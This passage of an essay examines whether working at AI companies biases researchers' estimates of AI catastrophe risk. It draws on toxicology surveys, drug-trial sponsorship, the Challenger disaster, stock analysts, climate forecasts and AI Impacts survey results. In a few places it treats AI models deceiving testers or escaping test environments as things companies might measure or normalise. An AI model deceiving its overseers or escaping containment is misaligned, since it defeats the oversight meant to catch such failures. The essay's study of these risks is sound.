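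Bengio's account has become harsher over time. In 2023 he wrote that he had believed arguments common among AI researchers. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he says he "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning" so that he could keep doing the work he loved. People who change their minds often judge their earlier selves harshly. The AI systems of 2019 were weak enough that a sensible person could expect human-level AI to take decades, and any good scientist would have looked for ChatGPT's failures.

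Scientific caution can also produce low estimates of risk, even without self-interest. Bengio recalls in a 2023 essay that the physicist Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. An AI researcher with Fermi's habits might dismiss a 10% risk of catastrophe in the same way.

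Bengio now has an incentive to overstate the risk. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and in October 2026 he wrote that the governments of Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work. A critic who accepts his admission of motivated reasoning could accuse him of it again, now in favour of alarm.

### The same charge against both sides

The essay *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* describes Alan, a fictional manager at a large technology company. Alan hopes that AI will pay for his wife's dream house and his daughter's university, so he avoids thinking about extinction and tells himself that "doomers" are holding back progress. One could as easily invent Alma, who runs an AI safety charity. Her income, friendships and reputation depend on the danger being real, so she tells herself that reassuring experiments are badly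 designed. Both stories would also work about climate change or nuclear war. If anyone can be accused of motivated reasoning on any subject, accusing one person of it doesn't show who is right.

This is a good objection, and research on politics supports it. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide* argues that liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to reject science that conflicts with their attitudes. An old principle also holds that motives shouldn't matter in science. MacCoun (1998) cites the sociologist Robert Merton's norm of universalism, which holds that people should judge scientific work by impersonal criteria, whoever did it. If Alan has a good argument that AI is controllable, his interest in his wife's dream house does not make the argument worse.

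But when Alan tells a pollster that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, nobody can check the reasoning behind the number. Anyone who uses it has to trust his judgment, so his motives matter in a way they wouldn't if he had published a proof.

Wishful thinking also seems to favour reassurance on both sides. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, and many people who warn about AI also hope that it will cure diseases, so Alma has reason to welcome good news too. But people also like to be proved right and to keep their friends, and someone who has predicted disaster for 20 years may find a safe outcome embarrassing. We can't tell which of these motives is stronger just by listing them.

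The objection also does not show that the two sides are equally biased. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Each group counted more infractions by the opposing team than that team's own supporters did. Both groups were biased, yet one team may still have played much dirtier than the other. Knowing that each group had a favourite is not enough to settle whether it did.

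### What would make the charge informative

Alexander used the order of events to defend company leaders who warn about AI, and it can also help test whether working at an AI company makes people less worried. A company could ask recruits and narrowly rejected applicants to estimate the chance of catastrophe before the recruits start work, then ask both groups again three years later. If the recruits' average fell from 12% to 6% while the rejected applicants' average stayed at 12%, working at the company would probably be the reason. Even this would not prove bias, because the recruits might have learned something reassuring on the job.

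A more direct test would give reviewers a study with identical methods but different results. Half would read that a model deceived its testers, and half that it behaved well. Perhaps industry researchers would mark the alarming version down by two points out of ten, while safety researchers would mark the reassuring version down by half a point. The scores would then show which result each group favored and by how much. Since prior beliefs also affect how people judge a study, the best comparison would be between reviewers who think catastrophe equally likely but work for different kinds of employer.

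Staff at a frontier developer could also forecast near-term events, such as how many times its models will escape a test environment next year. If they guess too low year after year, while outsiders with the same information do not, that is a reason to distrust their estimates of larger risks. The same applies to safety researchers who always guess too high.

Bengio asks people on both sides to examine their own biases, but such a request may not achieve much. When Babcock and Loewenstein told people in the lawsuit experiment about self-serving bias, their predictions didn't change. They expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Listing the weaknesses in their own case did reduce the bias. A pollster could likewise ask respondents to write down the best reasons their estimate might be wrong before they give it. If industry researchers' median estimate then rose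 from 3% to 6% while safety researchers' stayed at 25%, the industry researchers would seem to have been neglecting more of the evidence against their view.

Some respondents might move their estimates just because they guessed the pollster wanted them to, a problem Babcock and colleagues acknowledge in their own experiment. The pollster could ask another random group to list reasons why their estimate might be right, then compare the two groups.

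## What other industries show about experts judging their own products

Chemical companies, drug makers and stockbrokers pay experts to judge products the companies hope to sell. Researchers have compared these experts with similarly trained people who work elsewhere, and in some fields they could check forecasts against what happened. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophe that way, so older industries are the best available guide to how far an employer can sway expert judgment. How good a guide they are depends on whether their experts face pressures similar to those on people who build AI.

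### Toxicologists and cancer in animals

Toxicologists often have to judge whether a chemical that gives rats cancer would do the same to people. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) asked American toxicologists whether evidence of cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that a chemical will cause cancer in humans. *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues) repeated the question in Canada in 1993, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) asked it in Britain. They also asked more generally whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The table shows how many toxicologists agreed.

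| Toxicologists | Statement | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 in the US | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 22% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| 150 in Canada | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| 312 in Britain | Cancer in animals means cancer in humans | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |
| 150 in Canada | Animal reactions predict human ones | 68.2% | 71.7% | 68.4% |
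| 312 in Britain | Animal reactions predict human ones | 51.7% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to accept that a chemical that causes cancer in animals will cause it in people. Yet British industry toxicologists trusted animal tests in general more than academics did, and Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's shorter version of *Intuitive Toxicology* reports the same tendency in the US. Their confidence dropped when a test found cancer. Carla similarly accepts the methods used to study AI deception until they produce an alarming result.

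A toxicologist can have good scientific reasons for doubting a positive result. Laboratories give animals very large doses, and 85.5% of the British toxicologists agreed that animal studies overestimate the risk to humans because some cancers arise only at high doses. Industry toxicologists do more product testing than academics, so they may know more about this problem. The British academics also included more women, who rated most risks higher than men did.

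British academics were also more likely than industry toxicologists to call suntanning and alcohol moderate or high risks, by more than 15 percentage points in each case. Few toxicologists have salaries that depend on suntanning, which suggests that some of the difference comes from who takes industry jobs. Ben, for example, thought the risk of AI was low before he joined the company.

The gap between industry and universities on the cancer question was 27 percentage points in the US, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The British gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be chance, and the Canadian gap is not much more reliable. An affiliation effect is believable because the three surveys agree. The size of the effect is much less certain, and quoting only the American figures would probably exaggerate it.

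Neil and colleagues call the effect "a natural outgrowth of the scientific ambiguity". There was plenty of ambiguity in the Canadian survey, where only eight of the toxicologists agreed with an official panel about the results of all four animal studies of one chemical. Evidence about AI catastrophe is more ambiguous still, which leaves more room for an employer's influence. But while a chemical company's managers presumably want to hear that its chemicals are safe, Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so an employee there who wants to agree with the boss might raise their estimate of the risk.

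### When the government is the employer

Lynn (1986), in *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks*, interviewed 136 doctors and industrial hygienists, whose job is to protect workers from hazards. Lynn chose them at random from professional lists in three parts of the US. Of those in industry, 27% agreed that a substance conclusively shown to cause tumours in animals should count as a carcinogen that endangers people, compared with 52% in universities and 69% in government. In industry, 80% thought that carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm, compared with 37% in government. The differences remained after Lynn controlled for age, region, religion and father's education.

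Lynn's industry scientists also tended to be more conservative. Among people who voted for Carter or Reagan in 1980, 63% of those who believed in thresholds chose Reagan, compared with about 30% of those who didn't. Perhaps conservatives were more likely both to join companies and to doubt that small doses are dangerous. Very few of the industry scientists wanted weaker environmental rules, and 89% supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose, so they weren't just repeating their employers' views.

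Government scientists were the most cautious group in Lynn's study, but not in Barke and Jenkins-Smith's *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993), a study of 1,011 scientists and engineers. Those who worked for universities or for state and local governments saw greater risks in nuclear energy and waste than those who worked for federal organisations or private laboratories, or as business consultants. The pattern held whatever the scientists' field, although life scientists were more worried than physicists, chemists and engineers.

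The results probably differ because the federal government regulates workplace chemicals but builds nuclear weapons. The 1,011 scientists appear to be the members of a national science association whom Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues surveyed for *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*. They lived in Colorado and New Mexico, where federal sites produced or used nuclear materials. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also found that political ideology helped predict legislators' views of nuclear waste but not scientists', so politics is a weaker explanation here than in Lynn's study.

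If this is right, what an employer does matters more than whether it is a company. An AI safety charity and a government regulator both have missions based on the danger being real, so neither is a neutral standard for judging how biased a frontier developer's staff are. University researchers may be closer to neutral, but many helped to build the field.

In *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) compared two groups that look more like AI developers and safety researchers. They surveyed 872 scientists and engineers at US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group long critical of nuclear policy. All had at least a master's degree. Asked which of three theories about low doses of radiation was most likely to be correct, 70.2% of the laboratory staff and 47.7% of the Union's members chose the most reassuring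 one, that doses below some threshold do minimal harm. Barke and colleagues expected differences like this to come from a mixture of who joins each organisation, what their peers think and perhaps the organisations' interests, but the survey doesn't separate these causes.

They then asked which theory the government should assume when it sets safety standards. About half of each group switched to a more cautious theory than the one they believed, and fewer than 1% switched to a less cautious one. The same could happen with catastrophe estimates. An AI researcher who thinks the risk is 3% might say 10% if they think the question is about what governments should plan for. A pollster could ask for both numbers to find out how much of the gap between two groups is a disagreement about facts.

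### Drug trials and their sponsors

Drug companies often pay for the trials that test their own drugs. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies favoured a product, we would expect about 64% of industry studies to find that it worked and 67% to conclude in its favour.

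The industry studies did at least as well on the usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments properly. Cochrane concludes that sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss. For instance, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival. Its success might also have an innocent explanation, if it pays for large trials only when a drug already looks promising. An AI developer likewise chooses which dangers to test for, and a carefully run test of the wrong danger would still reassure people.

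The conclusions of industry studies also matched the studies' results less often. For example, in animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in the studies without industry money. Yet the conclusions favoured the statin in 18 of 19 industry studies, compared with 21 of 28 others, though this difference could be due to chance. A company about to spend heavily on human trials needs accurate animal data, even if it prefers favourable conclusions. AI developers also need accurate measurements of their models, so their test scores may deserve more trust than their summaries of those scores.

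Having company employees among the authors may also affect a trial's results. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 prominent industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with at least one industry author and 78.8% of those with none.

The evidence on drugs is a better guide to what AI companies publish than to what their employees believe. It is also weakest on harm, where the comparison with AI matters most. Only four papers in Cochrane's review compared findings about harm, and they did not settle whether industry studies were more or less likely than others to report favourable findings.

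### Managers and engineers on the space shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one.

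NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011, and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia. Two losses in 135 flights are about 260,000 times more likely if the risk of loss is 1 in 100 per flight than if it is 1 in 100,000.

Feynman wasn't sure whether the managers believed their own estimate of the shuttle's reliability. They might have exaggerated it to protect NASA's funding, or they might have been sincere and out of touch with their engineers. Challenger was carrying a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, when it broke apart. Managers who privately expected to lose one flight in 100 would have had good reason not to put her on board, so NASA's managers were probably sincere, like the bankers who bought second homes before the housing crash.

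Managers and engineers on the shuttle programme gave estimates of the risk of failure that differed by a factor of 1,000, although both groups depended on the programme for their living. An AI company might contain a similar split, and a survey that recorded only respondents' employers wouldn't reveal it. But it's hard to say which AI employees correspond to NASA's managers. Samuel Marks has the impression that senior people at Anthropic worry more than junior ones, which is the opposite of what Feynman found at NASA.

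The engineers also had a record of past failures to work from. A NASA safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 24. He allowed for the extra care NASA took with the shuttle and estimated its risk of failure at roughly 1 in 100. AI researchers have no record of earlier catastrophes to start from, so we can't assume that the more worried group is right about AI just because the more worried group was right about the shuttle.

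The managers' reasoning may be a more useful warning than their estimate. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger. On one flight it eroded a seal a third of the way through, and officials described this as a safety factor of three, as if the seal could have survived three times the damage. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the seals to erode at all. Each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable. An AI company whose models have escaped their test environments a few times without causing a disaster could easily make the same mistake.

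### Why stock analysts sound optimistic

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on which shares to buy. Many work for brokerage houses that earn money when clients trade, or that help the same companies sell new shares. The analysts' forecasts tend to be too optimistic, and researchers have separated two of the causes.

Stock analysts may be optimistic partly because optimism helps their careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. Accurate analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious house, but among equally accurate analysts, those whose forecasts were higher than their colleagues' also did better. Optimism mattered more, and accuracy less, when analysts covered shares that their own employer had helped to sell, which is harder to explain if brokers simply prefer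 optimistic people.

The other cause is that pessimistic analysts tend to stay silent. *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (McNichols and O'Brien, 1997) found that analysts tend to start covering companies they like and stop covering companies they think poorly of. If the most pessimistic analysts drop a company rather than annoy its managers with bad news, the average forecast rises. In the same way, an AI company's average estimate of the risk falls when its most worried researchers resign.

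Both causes could operate at AI companies. An anonymous survey might stop ambitious employees from understating the risk, but the pollster would still have to find out how many worried employees had not answered.

Stock analysts learn within months whether a forecast was right, yet their employers still rewarded optimism. Hong and Kubik found that careers depended even less on accuracy during the stock boom of the late 1990s. An AI researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% will never be scored on that estimate, so accuracy can't protect the researcher's career. But brokers paid analysts to make forecasts, while an AI engineer's manager may never learn the engineer's estimate.

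### Caution without a financial stake

Climate scientists have no financial stake in understating warming, but they have also tended to underestimate some dangers. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) compared earlier forecasts with what happened and argued that scientists err "on the side of least drama". Sea level, for example, rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006, while the best estimate of the UN's climate panel had been less than 2.

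Brysse and colleagues blame the habits that scientists learn in training. Scientists admire restraint and demand stronger proof for dramatic claims. Critics who accuse the field of alarmism add to the pressure. Scientists may also leave out a danger because they can't yet calculate it. In 2007 the UN panel projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. This range left out any future acceleration in the ice sheets' flow into the sea, because the panel didn't think the science was good enough to put a number on it. A reader who saw only the range might have assumed that the extra risk was zero.

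AI researchers could make the same error if they count only the routes to catastrophe demonstrated in experiments. This would lower risk estimates at universities as well as companies, as would the scientific caution that Bengio saw in Enrico Fermi.

The climate evidence has limits, though. Forecasts of average temperature were more accurate than those of sea level, so scientists did not underestimate everything. The UN panel's reports also need the agreement of many authors, and governments approve the summaries line by line, which must discourage dramatic claims. People answering an anonymous survey don't need anyone else to agree with their estimates. Restraint is also evidently weaker in AI, where prominent scientists and several company leaders have spoken publicly of human extinction.

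### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a prediction that seems to conflict with much of this. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, he wrote that the people who built and tested the guidance systems knew how much could go wrong and had doubts about the missiles' accuracy. People who supported the missile programme but did not do the technical work were much more confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were the most doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty dips among the supporters when plotted against distance from the work.

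O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, apply the idea to AI and expect the people closest to the technology to be less certain about it than those one step removed. The shuttle fits this pattern, since the engineers doubted its reliability more than their managers did. The toxicology surveys don't really test it, because they compared people by employer, not by how closely they had worked on a particular chemical. MacKenzie based his curve mainly on interviews, so it is better treated as a suggestion about where to look than as a law.

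Being uncertain about AI is also different from thinking catastrophe is likely. Suppose Hugo sells a company's models and is sure they are safe, so he puts the risk at 1%. Irene trains the models and thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, so her estimate should be 20%. Doubt raises the estimate in this case because there is far more room above 1% than below it. But doubt would lower a committed pessimist's estimate. Someone who has read a few frightening books and is sure that AI will kill everyone might say 95%, and could become less certain after a year of training models.

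The certainty trough therefore predicts that the people who train AI models will avoid very low and very high estimates, while their employers' interests would push them towards low ones. Both influences could be real, in which case a company's average will depend heavily on how many of its respondents resemble Irene and how many resemble Hugo. If a survey groups both under "industry", its readers can't tell whether a change in the average comes from a change in opinion or a change in who answered.

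## Whether industry researchers report lower risk than others

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, industry and academic researchers both gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of catastrophe, according to Grace and colleagues. If working for a company sways AI researchers as it seems to sway toxicologists, the industry researchers should have given a lower estimate.

That counts against the idea that working for an AI company makes most people much less worried. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or a large one confined to a few companies.

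### Industry and academia in 2023

The two groups had fairly similar training, since everyone in the survey had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Besides estimating the chance of extinction, respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows each group's median for each outcome. The columns don't add to 100% because each figure is a separate median.

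| Long-run outcome | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Industry researchers expected more good from AI than other researchers did, but thought extinction just as likely. This makes sense if people join companies because they believe the products will be useful, since they can believe that without thinking a catastrophe is unlikely. The difference in expected good is small, though. Hardly anyone would answer 12.75%, so that figure is presumably a median calculated by averaging two different middle answers, and a few more respondents could have changed it.

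Where people studied may matter too. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who studied in North America or Europe. They also gave good outcomes a higher probability. The comparison between industry and academia doesn't adjust for region, so if companies employed more of these respondents than universities did, that could explain industry's optimism. It could also have raised industry's extinction estimates enough to hide any downward influence from employers.

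### How large an effect equal medians can hide

Two groups can have the same median even if their answers differ a good deal, because the median is only the middle answer. The answers about extremely bad outcomes were spread widely enough for this to happen. About 42% of all respondents put the probability below 5%, 20% put it at 5% or more but below 10%, and 38% put it at 10% or more.

Suppose academics and industry researchers both privately hold exactly these views, but some industry researchers halve their answers. The people who do this are as likely to be worried as unworried.

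| Industry researchers who halve their answers | Industry answers below 5% | Industry median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 5% |
| One in three | 49% | 5% |
| One in two | 52% | Below 5% |
| All | 62% | Below 5% |

The equal medians are good evidence that industry researchers don't all halve the estimates they would give as academics, but a third of them could be doing so undetected. Comparing means would be more sensitive, because a mean of 9% would fall to 7.5% if a third of the group halved their estimates.

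### The round of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed the answers of 1,580.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling exaggerates the change in opinion, because many respondents chose round numbers and a small shift was enough to move the median from one to the next. Across the three versions of the question, the share who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. Concern did grow somewhat, since the share who favoured "much slower" AI progress also rose,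 from 5% to 9%.

Portfolio's account of the results doesn't break them down by employer. We can't assume that industry and academia still agree, because a difference of a few percentage points could now give one group a median of 5% and the other 10%. The survey also came too early to reflect the events of 2026.

The technology news site Cybernews ran a smaller, more recent poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. With 103 respondents, any of these percentages could be off by nearly ten points through chance alone.

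### Who answers, and who doesn't

Industry researchers were much less likely than others to answer the 2023 survey. Grace and colleagues randomly sampled 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, then used public information to guess where each of them worked. They report in their preprint that industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher, which implies a response rate of about 9%, compared with 15% overall. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report instead that industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, which implies a response rate of just under 10%.

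Giving industry its proper weight would leave the overall median at about 5%, because both groups had that median. Nonresponse is a bigger problem, since nine in ten industry researchers never answered. At a company with 100 researchers, for example, 60 might put the risk at 2% and 40 might put it at 10%. If only three of the 60 and seven of the 40 answered, the survey median would be 10%, even though the true median was 2%.

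A survey that over-represents worried people could hide a gap between industry and academia only if it over-represents them more among industry respondents. This is possible because AI Impacts paid respondents $50 for about 16 minutes' work, which is attractive to a graduate student but trivial to an engineer with millions of dollars in shares. The engineers who answered may therefore have been unusually interested in the subject.

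The survey's design limits this problem. AI Impacts sent a vague invitation, and people who opened the survey could see at most three pages before they had to answer something. Only the third page mentioned extinction. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything, and 95% of those who did answer reached the end. AI Impacts also calculated that the true median would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped the extinction question were exactly the least worried ones.

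The unchanged median among people who had hardly thought about the subject is also reassuring, since they are unlikely to have answered a survey to make a point about it. Those who had thought about it a lot gave a median of 9%. The preprint also reports that 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but this result is harder to trust because it seems inconsistent with the preprint's median of 5% for people who had thought more.

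Non-response can push the estimates either way. Researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher, and respondents who had studied there gave higher estimates, so a more complete sample might produce higher estimates. But some people may not respond because they think the subject already gets too much attention. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link where they could explain why they hadn't responded. Only 12 people used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

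A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* thought that the 15% response rate didn't seriously undermine the survey's main conclusions. That seems right for the conclusion that many AI researchers take the risk seriously, which would hold even with a fairly large error. A smaller error could distort a comparison between employers, because the expected difference may be only a few percentage points.

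### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts assigned different versions of its extinction question at random, so the 2023 survey also shows how much wording matters.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that they do so within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that humans' inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
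| Share of 100% given to "extremely bad" outcomes | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But respondents gave it the higher estimate, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. The mean was lowest when respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, though that question also told them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their estimates if it had any effect.

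Showing people examples can have a far larger effect. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, described in both versions of the survey paper, some college graduates saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before giving their own estimates in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean something tiny, because a person who believes the risk is 0.0001% would more naturally type 0% or 1%. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show which form of the question produces better estimates.

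Scientific American objected to the framing of the extinction question. Half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. But asking for the probability of a catastrophe may still make it seem more worthy of attention than an open question would.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. This is compatible with AI Impacts' median of 10%, because one person could give both answers. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, but is certain to spread false information widely, might name false information as the main worry. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and fewer than half said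 the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. AI Impacts criticises O'Donovan and colleagues for a response rate of 4% and for excluding about a fifth of completed surveys. The low response rate is a real weakness, though AI Impacts runs the rival survey and so has its own reason to be critical.

Survey questions about AI's overall effect don't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults, according to Portfolio. But people who expect AI to go well can still see a substantial risk. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. So even if industry experts were more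 positive than academics on Pew's question, the two groups might still agree about the risk of extinction.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress most resembled a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first mistakenly reported as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers complained, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The two figures can be very different. If every panellist were sure that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid, the average answer would be 23%, but the probability they gave to rapid progress would be close to zero.

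These effects are large enough to hide any plausible difference due to employer. Comparing industry researchers' estimates from one survey with academics' estimates from another is therefore unreliable. A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same question at the same time.

### Estimates from other groups

Other surveys have found much larger differences between groups than the 2023 survey found between industry and academia. The first four rows of this table come from a 2022 forecasting tournament, which Grace and colleagues describe in the journal version of their paper.

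| People asked | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| 15 general experts on existential risk | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
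| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 25% |

People who had made existential risk their profession gave higher estimates than other experts, and a gathering of safety leaders gave the highest. Upward selection, in which people who already think the risk is high choose to work on it, would produce this order. The order could also reflect differences in the questions, since extinction by 2100 is a narrower event than permanent disempowerment at any time, or possible changes in opinion between 2022 and 2026. Respondents also interpret disempowerment differently. One safety leader wouldn't count a future without today's kind of humans as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

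Before Nate Soares's talk at Harvard, he and Kestin asked the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The mean estimate was 50.5%, higher than in the survey. They attribute the difference mainly to who attended, but also point to the two years that had passed and to their use of ranges such as 40–60% instead of exact numbers. They had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI development without new safeguards.

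Field's 2025 survey comes closer to testing for differences between employers, because its 111 experts worked in three different roles. But that averages only 37 people per role. If 50% of one group and 70% of another agreed with a statement, the difference could still be due to chance. The survey is large enough to detect a huge gap between roles but too small to rule out a moderate one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions, then checks their accuracy over time, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. This record, which the other surveys lack, could show whether panellists from industry consistently underestimate smaller problems. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the panel expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did, so AI experts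 and AI company leaders should not be treated as the same group.

### What the absence of a gap could mean

The medians may be equal because employers have little effect on what people say in an anonymous survey. An engineer risks almost nothing by answering anonymously, and a team that uses AI to detect credit card fraud may have no reason to care what its members think about extinction. Incentives could still affect what executives tell journalists, as Coxon claimed, but a confidential survey of published researchers doesn't test that.

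Another possibility is that companies make people less worried but also attract people who were already worried. Suppose academics all put the risk at 10%. At a company, 90 ordinary engineers would have said the same, but their jobs have lowered their estimates to 8%. The company also employs ten safety researchers who put the risk at 28%, so the mean estimate at the company is 10%, the same as among academics.

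But the company's median is 8%, because ten very worried people can raise a mean a lot while barely moving a median. The 2023 survey found equal medians, so a small group of safety researchers is unlikely to have offset a drop of that kind among everyone else. For such a drop to go unseen, either companies would have to differ more broadly in who joins them, such as by having more people from regions where estimates are high, or the drop would have to be too small to show in the median. Comparing engineers with academics who do similar work, with safety researchers left out of both groups, would test this.

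The effect might also exist only at frontier developers, where shares are worth most and the company's future depends on advanced AI. "Industry" in these surveys includes any company whose researchers publish, and AI Impacts thinks frontier developers' staff are probably under-represented. Suppose ten of every 100 industry respondents worked at a frontier developer, and the rest answered like the whole 2023 sample. Even if all ten said 0%, only about 48% of industry answers would be below 5%, and the industry median would still be 5%.

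It's also possible that frontier developers' staff are more worried than other researchers, as some of the employees Palisade interviewed seem to be. If they share their leaders' expectations of fast progress, they have an extra reason to be afraid. The surveys don't show whether their risk estimates are unusually low or unusually high.

The medians would also be equal if academics and industry researchers had both lowered their estimates by the same amount. Professors can have their own motives for looking away from the danger, as Bengio did, and many academics hope to work for an AI company one day or supervise students who do. Comparing universities with companies therefore measures only the extra influence of working for a company.

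Working in industry seems unlikely to have had a large effect on the anonymous estimates of the ordinary industry researchers who answered. The surveys provide very little evidence about researchers at frontier developers. Testing for an effect there would require asking the same question of a random sample of those researchers and a matching sample of academics. If 51% of academics and 41% of frontier researchers put the risk at 10% or more, a survey would need about 390 respondents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a 10% response rate, about 3,900 researchers from frontier developers would have to be invited, which would probably require the companies' help.

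## Which way the biases push a pooled estimate

Safety researchers' estimates may be too high and industry researchers' too low. Whether these errors cancel when a pollster averages the estimates depends on how many people from each group answered, how far off each group is, and which kind of average the pollster used.

### A model with invented numbers

In a hypothetical survey, 100 AI experts would all put the chance of catastrophe at 5% if nothing biased them. Bias leads the ten safety researchers among them to say 25% and the thirty industry researchers to say 2.8%, while the other sixty say 5%.

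In log-odds, the safety researchers' answer is about 1.85 too high and the industry researchers' answer about 0.60 too low. The error in the average is the safety researchers' share of the sample times their upward shift, minus the industry researchers' share times their downward shift:

pooled error = 0.10 × 1.85 − 0.30 × 0.60 ≈ 0

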